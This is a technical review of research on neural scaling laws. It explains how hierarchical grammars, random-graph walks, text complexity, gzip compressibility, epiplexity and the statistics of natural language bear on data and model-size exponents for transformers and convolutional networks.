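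D_ℓ ≈ v·m^(ℓ+2) / (1 − f)

In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) argued that convolutional networks should be able to use the strategy that needs less data, while transformers need the larger amount. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the sequence, so whatever the filter learns at one position applies at all the others.

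To turn these thresholds into a scaling law, one also needs to know how much each level improves the predictions. Without any context there are v candidates for the last token. Every level of the tree that the network can use eliminates all but a fraction f of the wrong ones. After it has recovered ℓ levels of hidden symbols, the average number of candidates is about

1/(1 − f) + v·f^(ℓ+1)

Cagnetta and Wyart showed that the loss is at most the logarithm of this number. The term 1/(1 − f) remains however deep the tree is, because a few wrong tokens always happen to fit. This term determines the irreducible loss. The table gives the values of an exact version of their bound for the example, where the loss starts at 2.77 nats.

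| Levels of hidden symbols recovered | Earlier tokens in use | Loss is at most | Examples for a transformer | Examples for a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.55 | under 100 | under 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.72 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.35 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.24 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The bound would approach 0.21 in a very deep tree. Eventually, each further level cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 1/f, or about four. The earlier steps in this table cut it by factors of only 2.6 and 3.5 because the loss depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

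The transformer pays for each fourfold cut with 16 times the data, so its data exponent is α_D = log 4 / log 16 = 1/2. The convolutional network pays with four times the data, which makes its exponent log 4 / log 4 = 1. In general,

α_D = log(1/f) / (2 log m) for transformers, and α_D = log(1/f) / log m for convolutional networks

The power law arises without a Zipf distribution, since all the rules are equally common. It arises because each level of the hierarchy multiplies the data required by one constant and divides the reducible loss by another.

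In these formulas, the exponent also depends strongly on the structure of the data. If v rises to 32 and m to 8, f is still 1/4, so learning a level reduces the loss as much as before. But the extra synonyms weaken the correlations, and a transformer now needs 64 times as much data to learn each further level. Its exponent falls to 1/3, so halving the reducible loss takes eight times the data, compared with four times in the original grammar. A convolutional network's exponent, which is twice the transformer's for any grammar, also falls, from 1 to 2/3.

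### Transformers and convolutional networks on the same grammars

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues tested these predictions by training four-layer transformers and convolutional networks on grammars with four levels. They generated a fresh batch of 128 sentences for every training step, so the number of examples was proportional to the number of steps. The simplified transformers had only attention layers, in which every position can draw on information from every other. The convolutional filters each read two neighbouring symbols without overlapping, so every layer halved the length of the sequence. Making either kind of network wider did not change the results, so the measured exponents are data exponents.

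The transformer's loss fell in steps, levelling off near the values the researchers had calculated for an ideal predictor limited to one earlier token, then three, then seven. For several combinations of v and m, the overall decline followed the predicted power law. The convolutional network went through the same stages much faster, and its loss followed the steeper power law the theory predicts for it.

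The researchers also trained the two architectures with different optimisers. The convolutional network used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one step size to all parameters, and the transformer used Adam, which adapts the step size for each. To test whether this mattered, they trained a transformer with SGD on the grammar with v = 16 and m = 4. It needed more steps than the Adam version by a constant factor, and the two curves overlapped when the researchers rescaled the horizontal axis. The optimiser changed the coefficient but not the exponent, much as Hestness and colleagues had found for character-level language models.

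Convolutional networks differ from transformers mainly in looking only at neighbouring symbols and using the same filter at every position. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues separated these differences with locally connected networks, which look only at neighbouring symbols but have separate weights for each position. On a grammar with v = 24 and m = 6, the locally connected network matched the convolutional one for two steps and then fell behind. From there its curve had the same shape as the transformer's, apart from a constant factor in the number of steps. Shared filters therefore seem to account for the higher exponent. The timing also fits the theory, under which the two strategies need the same amount of data for the first two steps and different amounts afterwards.

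Shared weights alone do not explain the difference, because a transformer also applies the same weight matrices at every position. But it has no built-in unit that processes every adjacent pair in the same way. It has to learn from its position markers which tokens belong together, and apparently it does so position by position. The derivation shows how much data each strategy needs, but does not prove that a transformer must learn this way. The experiments show which strategy each network's learning curve matches.

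More direct evidence that the networks recover hidden symbols comes from Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, who altered sentences in two ways. They either replaced a hidden symbol and everything below it, or kept the symbol but expanded it by a different rule. After each drop in the loss, replacing the relevant symbol changed the last layer's activity considerably, while expanding it differently had little lasting effect. The network had learned to represent the hidden symbol regardless of which synonym expressed it. Convolutional networks showed the same pattern.

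Cagnetta and Wyart tested the other half of the explanation, that the loss falls because the network can use more of the context. They trained transformers on fixed sets of examples and limited the context. With only three earlier tokens available, for example, the loss should stop falling at the level that three tokens allow, however much data the network has. The learning curves levelled off as predicted.

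A model's prediction horizon is the number of earlier tokens it can use to improve its predictions, given the amount of data D it has trained on. In the grammar with m = 4 and s = 2, a transformer needs 16 times the data to double its horizon, so the horizon grows as D^(1/4). In general it grows as D^(1/(2β)), where β is the exponent with which correlations between tokens decay with distance, so the horizon grows more slowly when correlations decay faster.

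### When some rules are rarer than others

The original model leaves out a well-known property of language, that some words and constructions are far more common than others. Both Hutter and Michaud et al. derived their exponents from Zipf distributions of such frequencies. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart assigned Zipf frequencies, with a defined as before, to the m rules on one level of the tree and left the rules on all other levels equally likely.

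The effect depended on the task. For classification with equally likely rules, the learning curve is S-shaped, because all the rules become detectable at about the same amount of data. Zipf frequencies spread these thresholds out. When the uneven rules are on the bottom level, a rule of probability p_k becomes detectable after about v·m^(L−1)/p_k examples. In the grammars that the researchers tested, a network can classify a sentence reliably only if it has learned every bottom-level rule in it, and there are s^(L−1) of those. The classification error is therefore roughly s^(L−1) times the probability that a single rule is still too rare, which works out as

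error ≈ s^(L−1) · (D / (v·m^(L−1)))^(−a/(1+a))

Hutter found the same exponent, a/(1+a), for a learner that memorises items. The network here does more than memorise, since most of the test sentences are new to it, but its progress still depends on how soon it encounters the rare rules.

The nesting affects only the coefficient in this formula and the point at which the power law begins. With v = m = 100 and L = 2, the curve follows the power law only beyond about 10,000 examples, and each additional level would multiply that number by 100. A curve fitted to data from before that point would give the wrong exponent. Convolutional networks trained on several grammars matched the predicted curves for different values of a and m. The results were similar when the Zipf rules were at the top of the tree instead of the bottom.

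For next-token prediction, the Zipf distribution did not change the overall exponent, which remained log(1/f)/(2 log m) regardless of a. Rare rules still take longer to learn, but their rarity multiplies the data requirement by the same factor at every level of the tree. Going one level deeper still takes m² times the data and reduces the remaining loss by the same proportion as before.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart confirmed this with four-layer transformers on a grammar with v = 32, m = 8 and four levels. They varied the rule frequencies from even to the case where each bottom-level hidden symbol always used a single rule. All the curves approached a decline with the predicted exponent of 1/3, though their floors and earlier shapes differed.

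The Zipf exponent did affect how the loss fell within the first step of the curve. A network has to memorise which tokens go together before it can use any hidden symbols, and Hutter's theory describes this memorisation well. On a single-level grammar with v = 128 and m = 32, the loss of a one-layer transformer approached its floor as D^(−a/(1+a)).

This result complicates the quantization model, in which the frequencies of facts and skills determine the exponent. In these grammars, the same uneven frequencies set the exponent for one task but not for the other. Finding Zipf's law in a corpus's vocabulary is therefore not enough to show that rare items control a language model's scaling. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart concluded that hierarchical structure is a prime candidate for explaining the scaling laws of large language models.

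That conclusion depends on features of the grammar that may not carry over to text. Each symbol has only m rules, so even the rarest eventually appears in the training data. If there were always more rare rules to learn, both sources of difficulty would persist, and the slower of the two declines would probably dominate at large scale. The Zipf decline would be the slower one if a were small enough. The researchers also made the rule frequencies uneven on only one level at a time. They expected the same outcome with Zipf rules on every level but did not test it.

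### What the grammars leave out

The convolutional network had a considerable advantage in these experiments because its designers built it to match the tree. It had one layer per level, and each filter covered exactly one group of siblings, so the network did not have to learn where the groups began and ended. Phrases in natural language vary in length, so no fixed filter could line up with them. The result shows that an architecture can change the exponent when it closely fits the structure of the data. It is not evidence that convolutional networks would beat transformers on text, which would have to be tested on real data.

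The task may also have put the transformer at a disadvantage. The transformer predicted only the last token of each sentence, so most of the sentence was far from the target. A standard language model predicts every token, so every part of the text has a target nearby. That might help a transformer learn the rules once and apply them everywhere, which would narrow the gap between the exponents. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues did not test this.

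Real sentences also lack a fixed tree, and their parts can be ambiguous. In "the complex houses", "houses" may be a noun or a verb, and the reader needs more of the sentence to decide. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) uses artificial languages with both properties. Their rules expand a symbol into two or three others, so sentences vary in length and the same string can have several trees. A network therefore has to learn which tokens belong together as well as what they stand for.

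The approach based on correlations still worked in a classification task after these changes. Parley and colleagues calculated that the number of examples a network needs to identify the top symbol should grow as v² when there are few rules and little ambiguity, and as v⁵ when there are three levels and a quarter of all pairs and triples are grammatical. Convolutional networks matched both predictions. When ambiguity was so high that some sentences had no single correct answer, the loss fell to the lowest value any predictor could reach.

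On the grammars with little ambiguity, Parley and colleagues also compared a transformer, a convolutional network, and a network with the possible group sizes built into its layers. For all three, the data requirement grew with the vocabulary in proportion to v², but the coefficient depended on the architecture. With three levels, the network with built-in group sizes needed far less data than the transformer, and the convolutional network was in between.

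The experiments with varying trees also changed the task, so they don't show that varying trees remove the difference in exponents. Even with fixed trees, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues had found that convolutional networks and deep networks without shared filters need similar amounts of data for classification. A likely reason is that every token in a fixed tree is equally far from the top symbol. No position has an especially strong correlation from which a network could learn the rules first, so shared filters help less. In next-token prediction, some tokens are much closer to the target than others. Parley and colleagues left that task for future work, so it is unknown whether the difference in exponents survives in less regular languages.

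The theory also assumes that a network learns a rule as soon as the relevant correlation becomes detectable. The experiments are consistent with this assumption, but nobody has derived it for transformers trained by gradient descent. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn these grammars layer by layer from labelled examples. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) gives a proof for an explicit algorithm that clusters groups of tokens by their contexts, replaces each group with its cluster's label, and repeats. Cagnetta and Wyart also co-authored all the papers whose experiments are described here, and replication by other researchers would strengthen the evidence for the difference between architectures.

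For a forecaster, the theory's largest gap is that it gives α_D, the exponent for data, but not α_N, the exponent for model size. Cagnetta and Wyart listed the role of the number of parameters as an open question. The return to compute depends on both exponents. If α_N were 1/2 for both architectures in the 16-symbol grammar, doubling α_D from 1/2 to 1 would raise the compute exponent only from 1/4 to 1/3. Halving the reducible loss would then take 8 times the compute instead of 16.

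## Experiments with random graphs, simplified text and graded grammars

Barkeshli and colleagues measured α_N and α_D on much simpler data than hierarchical grammars produce. They began with sequences that have no hierarchy and no power laws, and the loss still fell as a power law in both model size and dataset size.

### Random walks on a random graph

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. A random walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves along a randomly chosen edge. If each node is a token, a walk is a kind of text. The next token depends only on the current one, so a perfect predictor needs only a table of each node's neighbours.

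The main experiment used an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of sharing an edge. It had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, so a typical node had 13 neighbours. The walk was equally likely to move to any of them, so even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 2.6 nats, the logarithm of 13. All nodes occur about equally often, and correlations along a walk fade exponentially with distance.

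Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of various widths on walks of 50 nodes. They tried 14 learning rates for each combination of model size and amount of data, and kept the best result. They fitted a separate curve for each amount of data and each model size. The exponents averaged 1.03 for model size (α_N) and 0.75 for data (α_D). Power laws fitted better than exponential curves, with about a seventh of the squared error for model size and a twenty-fourth for data.

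Several theories in which the data determine the exponent would not predict this. In Hutter's model, the error falls exponentially when all items are equally common. The spectral theories depend on eigenvalues that fall as a power law, and the eigenvalues of a random graph do not fall this way.

The power law in data has a simple explanation, however. Consider a learner that only counts how often each node follows each other node. For a node with k neighbours, it has to estimate k − 1 independent probabilities, since the last one follows from the rest. After n visits to the node, sampling error in these estimates adds about (k − 1)/(2n) to the loss there. In D tokens, a node with frequency p receives about pD visits, and its share of the average loss is also p. The frequency therefore cancels:

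L − E ≈ Σ p · (k − 1)/(2pD) = Σ (k − 1)/(2D), summed over all nodes

For this graph the sum is about 49,000/D, so a million tokens would leave 0.05 nats of reducible loss and two million would leave half that. The exponent is 1 for any finite graph, as in the variance-limited scaling that Bahri and colleagues described. Hutter's learner avoids this slow decline because each of its items has one certain label, which it can memorise after seeing it once, whereas a learner trained on random walks has to estimate probabilities.

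Loss can therefore fall as a power law in the amount of training data even when the data themselves contain no power law. But the transformer's exponent was 0.75, so halving its reducible loss took 2.5 times as much data. Counting, with an exponent of 1, would have needed only twice as much and would have done better in the long run. The transformer's lower exponent must come from its architecture, its training or the range over which the researchers fitted the curve.

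The power law in model size is harder to explain because counting offers no baseline for it. Training makes a single pass over the data, so models trained on the same amount of data take the same number of steps, and larger models must be learning more from each step. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may find low-loss solutions more easily in larger models, or that power laws may develop in a network's internal activations, but they tested neither idea. They also warn that the curve might not hold if the small models were trained better, since small models often fail to learn solutions they could represent.

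Results on other graphs varied widely. In the table, an uneven walk is more likely to follow some edges than others, but the probabilities do not follow a power law. The Barabási–Albert graph does contain power laws. It grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges.

| Graph | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | 0.67 | 0.68 |
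| Erdős–Rényi, 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| The same, uneven walk | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Barabási–Albert, 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| The same, uneven walk | 2.17 | 0.85 |

At 8,000 nodes, adding a power law to the connections barely changed α_D and lowered α_N by not much more than the spread between individual fits. Changing the size of an Erdős–Rényi graph, which has no power law at any size, moved α_N from 0.67 to 2.44. These results are evidence against the idea that power-law losses must come from power-law data, and also against universality, the hypothesis that many kinds of data share the same exponents.

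The largest values deserve caution, because an exponent of 1.36 for data is steeper than a counting argument allows in the long run and may describe only a temporary stretch of the curve. On that graph, the power law in model size had a third of the squared error of an exponential. The fits were sensitive to the range of points included, and the random-graph results depended on a careful search for learning rates. Uneven walks gave cleaner power laws, especially on the largest graph, so structure in the data may make a power law cleaner even where it isn't needed to produce one.

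### From word pairs to web text

Barkeshli and colleagues then built a series of datasets of increasing complexity between random walks and real language. The simplest is bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The researchers counted adjacent pairs of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, dropped pairs that occurred five times or fewer, and generated text from the remaining 33 million. This text is a random walk on a weighted graph with about 50,000 nodes. It has realistic word frequencies and pairs of neighbouring words, but longer phrases occur only by chance.

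For the next levels, they trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on FineWeb-Edu and sampled new text from these models. The top level is FineWeb-Edu itself. They then trained new two-layer transformers to predict each kind of text.

The last column of the table combines the average exponents with the standard formula, so it is only a rough guide.

| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | α_N | α_D | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
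|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 7 times |
| Sampled from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 16 times |
| Sampled from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 18 times |
| Real web text, maximal-update parameterization | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 22 times |
| Real web text, standard parameterization | 3.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 28 times |

Moving from bigram text to real text at least triples the compute needed to halve the reducible loss. This is some of the most direct evidence that data affect the exponents, because the first four rows use the same architecture and training method. Most of the change comes in the first step, from bigram text to text where the next token depends on more than the previous one. Later differences are smaller than or similar to the spread between individual fits.

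The researchers say that α_N falls steadily as the text becomes more complex, while α_D stays near 0.5. With matched training, however, α_N is 0.50 both for text from a two-layer transformer and for real text. It falls between these two only if the standard runs are used for real text.

The use of small networks may also have obscured differences among the most complex datasets. Text sampled from a four-layer transformer gave nearly the same results as text from a two-layer one, and Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that a two-layer network cannot learn the difference between them. If so, it may also fail to learn much of what distinguishes real text from either.

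The last two rows of the table are for the same corpus but different parameterizations, which are rules for how the initial weights and learning rates change as a network gets wider. Under the standard rules, wider networks may change their internal features by different amounts than narrow ones. The maximal-update rules keep these changes about the same size at every width. Switching between the two sets of rules changed α_N by 0.15, more than any step on the ladder except the first.

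The comparison is confounded because the standard runs also used a context of 100 tokens instead of 50 and batches of 512 sequences instead of 100, and the researchers call the result preliminary. But if any of these choices can shift α_N that much, a difference in α_N between models trained separately on two datasets is weak evidence of a difference between the data.

A higher α_N did not reliably bring a higher return to compute either. The maximal-update runs had a lower α_D, which offset part of the gain in two-layer networks and outweighed it in four-layer networks. In the four-layer networks, α_N was 0.51 under maximal-update rules and 0.39 under standard ones, while α_D was 0.36 and 0.55 respectively. Halving the reducible loss in these networks would take about 27 times the compute under maximal-update rules and 21 times under standard ones, whereas in two-layer networks the maximal-update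 rules required the smaller increase.

### Grammars of graded complexity

Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, looked for a number that anyone could measure on a dataset before training and use to adjust the scaling law. He generated text from probabilistic context-free grammars, whose rules have different probabilities. These grammars have a tree structure like the Random Hierarchy Model's, but their rules vary in length and a sentence may have more than one tree.

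Four settings controlled the complexity of a grammar: the number of hidden symbols, the number of tokens, the number of expansions per symbol, and the length of an expansion. The simplest of the six grammars had three hidden symbols and 20 tokens, with at most two expansions per symbol. The most complex had 100 hidden symbols and 2,000 tokens, with up to 100 expansions per symbol and up to 30 symbols per expansion.

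Pandey measured complexity with gzip, a common file compression program, which replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. The gzip ratio, H, is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a higher H means the data are harder to compress. H rose from 0.11 for the simplest grammar to 0.61 for the most complex.

For each grammar, he trained models of six sizes (4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on six amounts of data (100,000 to 100 million tokens). He then fitted the standard formula and reported the results for five datasets. The last column below follows from the two exponents.

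| gzip ratio H | Floor E | α_N | α_D | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | −0.73 | 1.05 | 1.31 | C^0.55 |
| 0.23 | −0.26 | 0.88 | 1.06 | C^0.55 |
| 0.32 | −1.45 | 0.93 | 0.60 | C^0.39 |
| 0.45 | −1,693 | 0.88 | 0.60 | C^0.40 |
| 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.14 | C^0.20 |

Both exponents fall as the data become harder to compress, but α_D falls faster. A developer with more compute should therefore spend more of it on data when the data are hard to compress, and more of it on parameters when they are easy. Straight lines through the fitted values gave

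α_N = 1.16 − 0.87H and α_D = 1.55 − 2.34H

The lines cross at an H of about 0.27, where model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Pandey fitted similar lines for the two coefficients and the floor, though the trend in the floor was not statistically significant.

He also tested whether gzip was a proxy for something simpler, such as vocabulary size. When he fixed the vocabulary at 300 tokens and varied the other settings, the exponents still fell as H rose. In a second check, which used only three grammars, he varied the settings but kept H between 0.32 and 0.40, and the exponents hardly changed.

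The fitted laws are a bigger problem. Four of the five fitted floors are negative, which is impossible for cross-entropy, and a floor of −1,693 nats means that the fit failed to separate the floor from the penalties. Changes in the exponents can compensate for a wrong floor in such fits, so the exponents are unreliable too. The straight lines also cannot extend far, because above an H of 0.66, just beyond the hardest grammar, α_D would be negative and more data would raise the loss.

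The largest model was trained on at most one token for every 14 parameters, far below the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. All models also started from the same learning rate. Small and large models usually need different learning rates, so some of the apparent effect of model size may come from poor tuning.

Computer code compresses better than ordinary text, so Pandey predicted that code models would use compute more efficiently with more parameters and less data than under the Chinchilla allocation. He estimated that this would save 24% of the compute needed to match StarCoder, a code-generation model.

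Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, found the opposite in a much larger study. They trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code from GitHub. The standard formula gave α_N = 0.485 and α_D = 0.298, so the best model size grows only as C^0.38 and most of any extra compute should go to data. They checked this with three further runs at one large budget:

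| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Loss on unseen code |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4 billion | 0.257 |
| 150 | 2.3 billion | 0.254 |
| 424 | 1.3 billion | 0.259 |

The differences are small, but the best result came at 150 tokens per parameter, as the fitted laws had predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, had found that GitHub code slightly favors parameters over data. Still, the study by Luo and colleagues seriously weakens the case for the gzip formula, because Pandey had chosen code as the example to support it.

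The two studies draw opposite conclusions from the repetitiveness of code. Pandey expected repetitive data to require fewer tokens, while Luo and colleagues think repetition makes code require more, because a model must process a lot of familiar material to reach anything new.

A simple grammar and a code repository can both compress well, but for different reasons. The grammar has only a few rules, and a model that has learned them has nothing left to learn. A repository has a lot of boilerplate but also a long tail of unusual functions, and a low gzip ratio does not measure how long that tail is.

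### Entropy, compressibility and epiplexity

Both teams reported that exponents fall as data become more complex, but complexity relates to entropy in opposite ways in the two studies. In the series of texts built by Barkeshli and colleagues, more complex text has lower entropy, because richer structure makes the next token easier to predict. Pandey's more complex grammars have higher entropy, for which he used compressibility as a proxy. Since α_N falls with complexity in both studies, entropy alone cannot determine it.

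Entropy need not predict the scaling exponents, because it measures what remains unpredictable after learning, while the exponents depend on how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn. In the Random Hierarchy Model, for example, raising the vocabulary from 16 to 64 symbols while keeping four expansions per symbol increases the entropy of 16-token sentences only from 1.47 to 1.56 nats per token, but doubles the data exponent predicted for the transformer, from 1/2 to 1.

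Entropy is also hard to measure on real text because nobody knows the true probabilities. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated it from the lowest floor among their fitted curves, which was 3.18 nats. But when they fitted the standard formula to the standard-parameterization runs on the same corpus, the floor was 2.80 nats. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with code. The standard formula gave a floor of 0.22 nats, while a more flexible formula fitted the same runs slightly better with a floor of zero.

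The gzip ratio takes little compute to calculate and needs no trained model, but it captures only simple regularities. Pandey's procedure compresses each sequence separately, so gzip cannot exploit a pattern that recurs only in other documents. It also cannot detect that two different strings play the same grammatical role. Random characters and a dense mathematical proof could both compress poorly, although a language model can learn something only from the proof.

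Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that separates learnable structure from noise. Suppose someone wants to send a dataset in as few bits as possible by first sending a program that assigns probabilities to the data, then encoding the data with those probabilities. A longer program can capture more patterns and so shorten the encoding. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, one minimises the total:

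length of program + expected length of the encoded data

The length of this best program is the epiplexity of the data. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to anyone with that much computing time. A repeating pattern has little of either, while random noise has a lot of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity.

The time limit distinguishes this measure from older ones. Finzi and colleagues illustrated the difference with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that update according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates, given its starting state. The starting state fully determines the answer, so the answer's ordinary conditional entropy is zero for every rule.

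The learning curves were nevertheless very different. The loss quickly reached its minimum for rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, and did not fall at all for rule 30, whose output looks random. For rule 54, which produces complex moving shapes, the loss fell slowly and kept falling, and only this rule had high epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs because it is impossible to search through all programs. The simpler of their two methods measures the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss starts high and falls for a long time, the model has absorbed a lot of information. The other method, which trains a second model on text generated by the first, is more rigorous but takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

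For data that follow the standard formula, the area has a closed form. When model size is not the limit, the reducible loss after t tokens is B/t^α_D. Adding up how far this exceeds its final value over D tokens gives

epiplexity ≈ α_D/(1 − α_D) · B · D^(1 − α_D)

With the refitted Chinchilla constants and 1.4 trillion tokens, the estimated epiplexity is about 60 billion nats, or 11 gigabytes. This is around 2% of the total information in the text, and the rest is unpredictable detail. Finzi and colleagues used the same method to estimate that language has more epiplexity than images or video.

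The measure's main weakness for forecasting is that this formula requires B and α_D, the numbers a forecaster wants to know. Epiplexity estimated this way can therefore summarise a measured scaling law but cannot replace the measurement. Two datasets with different exponents can have the same epiplexity at one scale and different amounts at another. The estimate also depends on the learner, since slow learning can enlarge the area under the curve. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by tuning the training and choosing the run that gives the shortest total description.

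Epiplexity may be more useful for choosing data than for predicting exponents. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) compared programs that generate synthetic training data. Small networks pretrained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better after further training. The rank correlation between epiplexity and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on that text was −0.64. The final loss on the synthetic data, a measure of entropy, was almost uncorrelated with that perplexity (−0.08).

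Epiplexity ranked similar programs less well. In two of three automated searches, the final program gave better results than an intermediate one but had lower epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is relevant to a given task.

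## Predicting the exponent from statistics of real text

Forecasters can't get a reliable exponent from either gzip or epiplexity. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposed a different formula, α_D = γ/(2β), with two inputs that describe the text. The correlation-decay exponent β measures how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. The entropy-decay exponent γ measures how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a predictor sees more of the preceding text.

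The formula extends the reasoning about artificial grammars to ordinary text without assuming a particular grammar. It predicted the slopes of the learning curves well on two small corpora. However, those slopes seem to describe the whole loss, including its floor, so they are hard to compare with most later estimates of α_D.

### From correlations to an exponent

A language model can learn to use the token n places back only if it can detect a relationship between tokens that far apart in its training data. Cagnetta and colleagues measure this relationship with a covariance matrix. For every pair of tokens, the matrix records how often one appears n places after the other, minus how often it would if the two were independent. Their vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, so the matrix has 67 million entries. They summarise it by its largest singular value, which measures the strength of its strongest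 pattern, and assume that this value falls as n^(−β).

As in the artificial grammars, a model can use this pattern only once it stands out from chance variation, which is of order D^(−1/2) in an estimate from D tokens. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) and ignoring constant factors gives the same prediction horizon as before, D^(1/(2β)). If β is 1, a model needs four times as much text to use context from twice as far back.

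The value of a longer horizon depends on the text. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token, in nats, for an ideal predictor that sees the n tokens before it. H_n cannot rise as n grows, and it approaches the floor E. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it does so as a power law:

H_n − E ∝ n^(−γ)

A model with a horizon of n tokens that makes good use of all of them has a loss close to H_n. Putting the horizon D^(1/(2β)) in place of n gives

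L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)), so α_D = γ/(2β)

In the 16-symbol grammar, for example, γ and β are both 2, and the formula gives the transformer's exponent of 1/2.

More data help a model look further back and make better use of the tokens already within its horizon. If the loss from poor use of those nearer tokens falls as D^(−δ), the total loss falls at the slower of the two rates, so α_D is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The formula therefore holds, and the statistics of the text determine the exponent, only if δ is larger than γ/(2β).

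Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to be true of many deep networks, but not of shallow networks, kernel methods or models that count phrases, which all need far more data as the context lengthens. They also leave open whether some other design could do better on real text than the formula predicts, as convolutional networks did on the grammars. So even in this theory, the data determine the exponent only for some architectures.

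### Hilberg's hypothesis

The assumption about H_n is older than language models. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and found that their uncertainty fell as they saw more of the preceding letters, up to about 100, after which he thought it levelled off. Hilberg argued in 1990 that the results instead fitted a power law that never levels off, with γ = 1/2 and a floor of zero (recounted in Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, 2026). The total information in a text would then grow only as the square root of its length, so a book four times as long would contain twice as much.

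The modern version of Hilberg's hypothesis allows the entropy per token to have a floor above zero. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) writes the entropy of the first n tokens as E·n plus a term that grows as n^(1−γ), where E is the floor and γ is between 0 and 1. No source with a finite number of states has entropy that grows this way.

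Estimates of γ depend heavily on the method. Dębowski cites measurements with a compression algorithm that imply a γ of about 0.2, with little variation between languages. Lufkin and colleagues list an earlier compression study whose exponents imply a γ of about 0.05, assuming the floor is zero. They also list a study with language models that implies values between 0.24 and 0.43.

### Measurements on two corpora

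Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

They estimated β by counting pairs of tokens. On TinyStories, the correlations followed a single power law at distances from 1 to 200 tokens, and most of the stories are shorter than 200 tokens. On WikiText, they followed a broken power law, with different exponents at short and long distances. The researchers used only distances up to 32 tokens because the horizons in their experiments fell in that range, so their estimate of β for WikiText is based on six points.

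Counting how often each context occurs does not work for estimating γ, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 550 billion contexts of three tokens, and most of them never occur in any corpus. The researchers instead trained language models and recorded the average loss after exactly n tokens of context, which they call the n-gram loss. This loss cannot be lower than H_n, the loss of an ideal predictor. The losses for short contexts settled as the training data increased, and the researchers fitted γ to the settled part of the curve. That part covered contexts of 1 to 16 tokens on TinyStories, but on WikiText only the first three points had clearly settled.

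| Corpus | γ | β | Data needed to double the horizon | Predicted α_D | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 3.4 times | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 3.7 times | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times |

On TinyStories, doubling the horizon removes about 20% of the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes a horizon 8.4 times as long. On WikiText, each doubling removes only 17%, so halving the loss takes a horizon almost 14 times as long. Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate of how much data is needed. Within one standard error, halving the reducible loss takes 33 to 56 times as much data on TinyStories and 65 to about 390 times as much on WikiText.

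These multiples are amounts of data and don't directly measure the return to compute. The researchers chose models large enough that extra parameters did not help, and trained most of them for 8 to 20 passes over the same text. Their theory, like the one for the grammars, does not give a value for α_N. If α_N were also 0.185 on TinyStories, halving the reducible loss would take 42 times the parameters and 42 times the data, or about 1,800 times the compute.

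The researchers used trained models to estimate γ and then tested the formula on the same models, which raises a question of circularity. However, the estimate compares losses at different context lengths for a fixed amount of data, while the test compares losses for different amounts of data. Several architectures also gave consistent values of γ on TinyStories, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and a model that looks up matching phrases in the training text. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) later found in *What's in a Tree?* that several kinds of language model converge to the same n-gram losses on TinyStories for contexts of up to 32 tokens.

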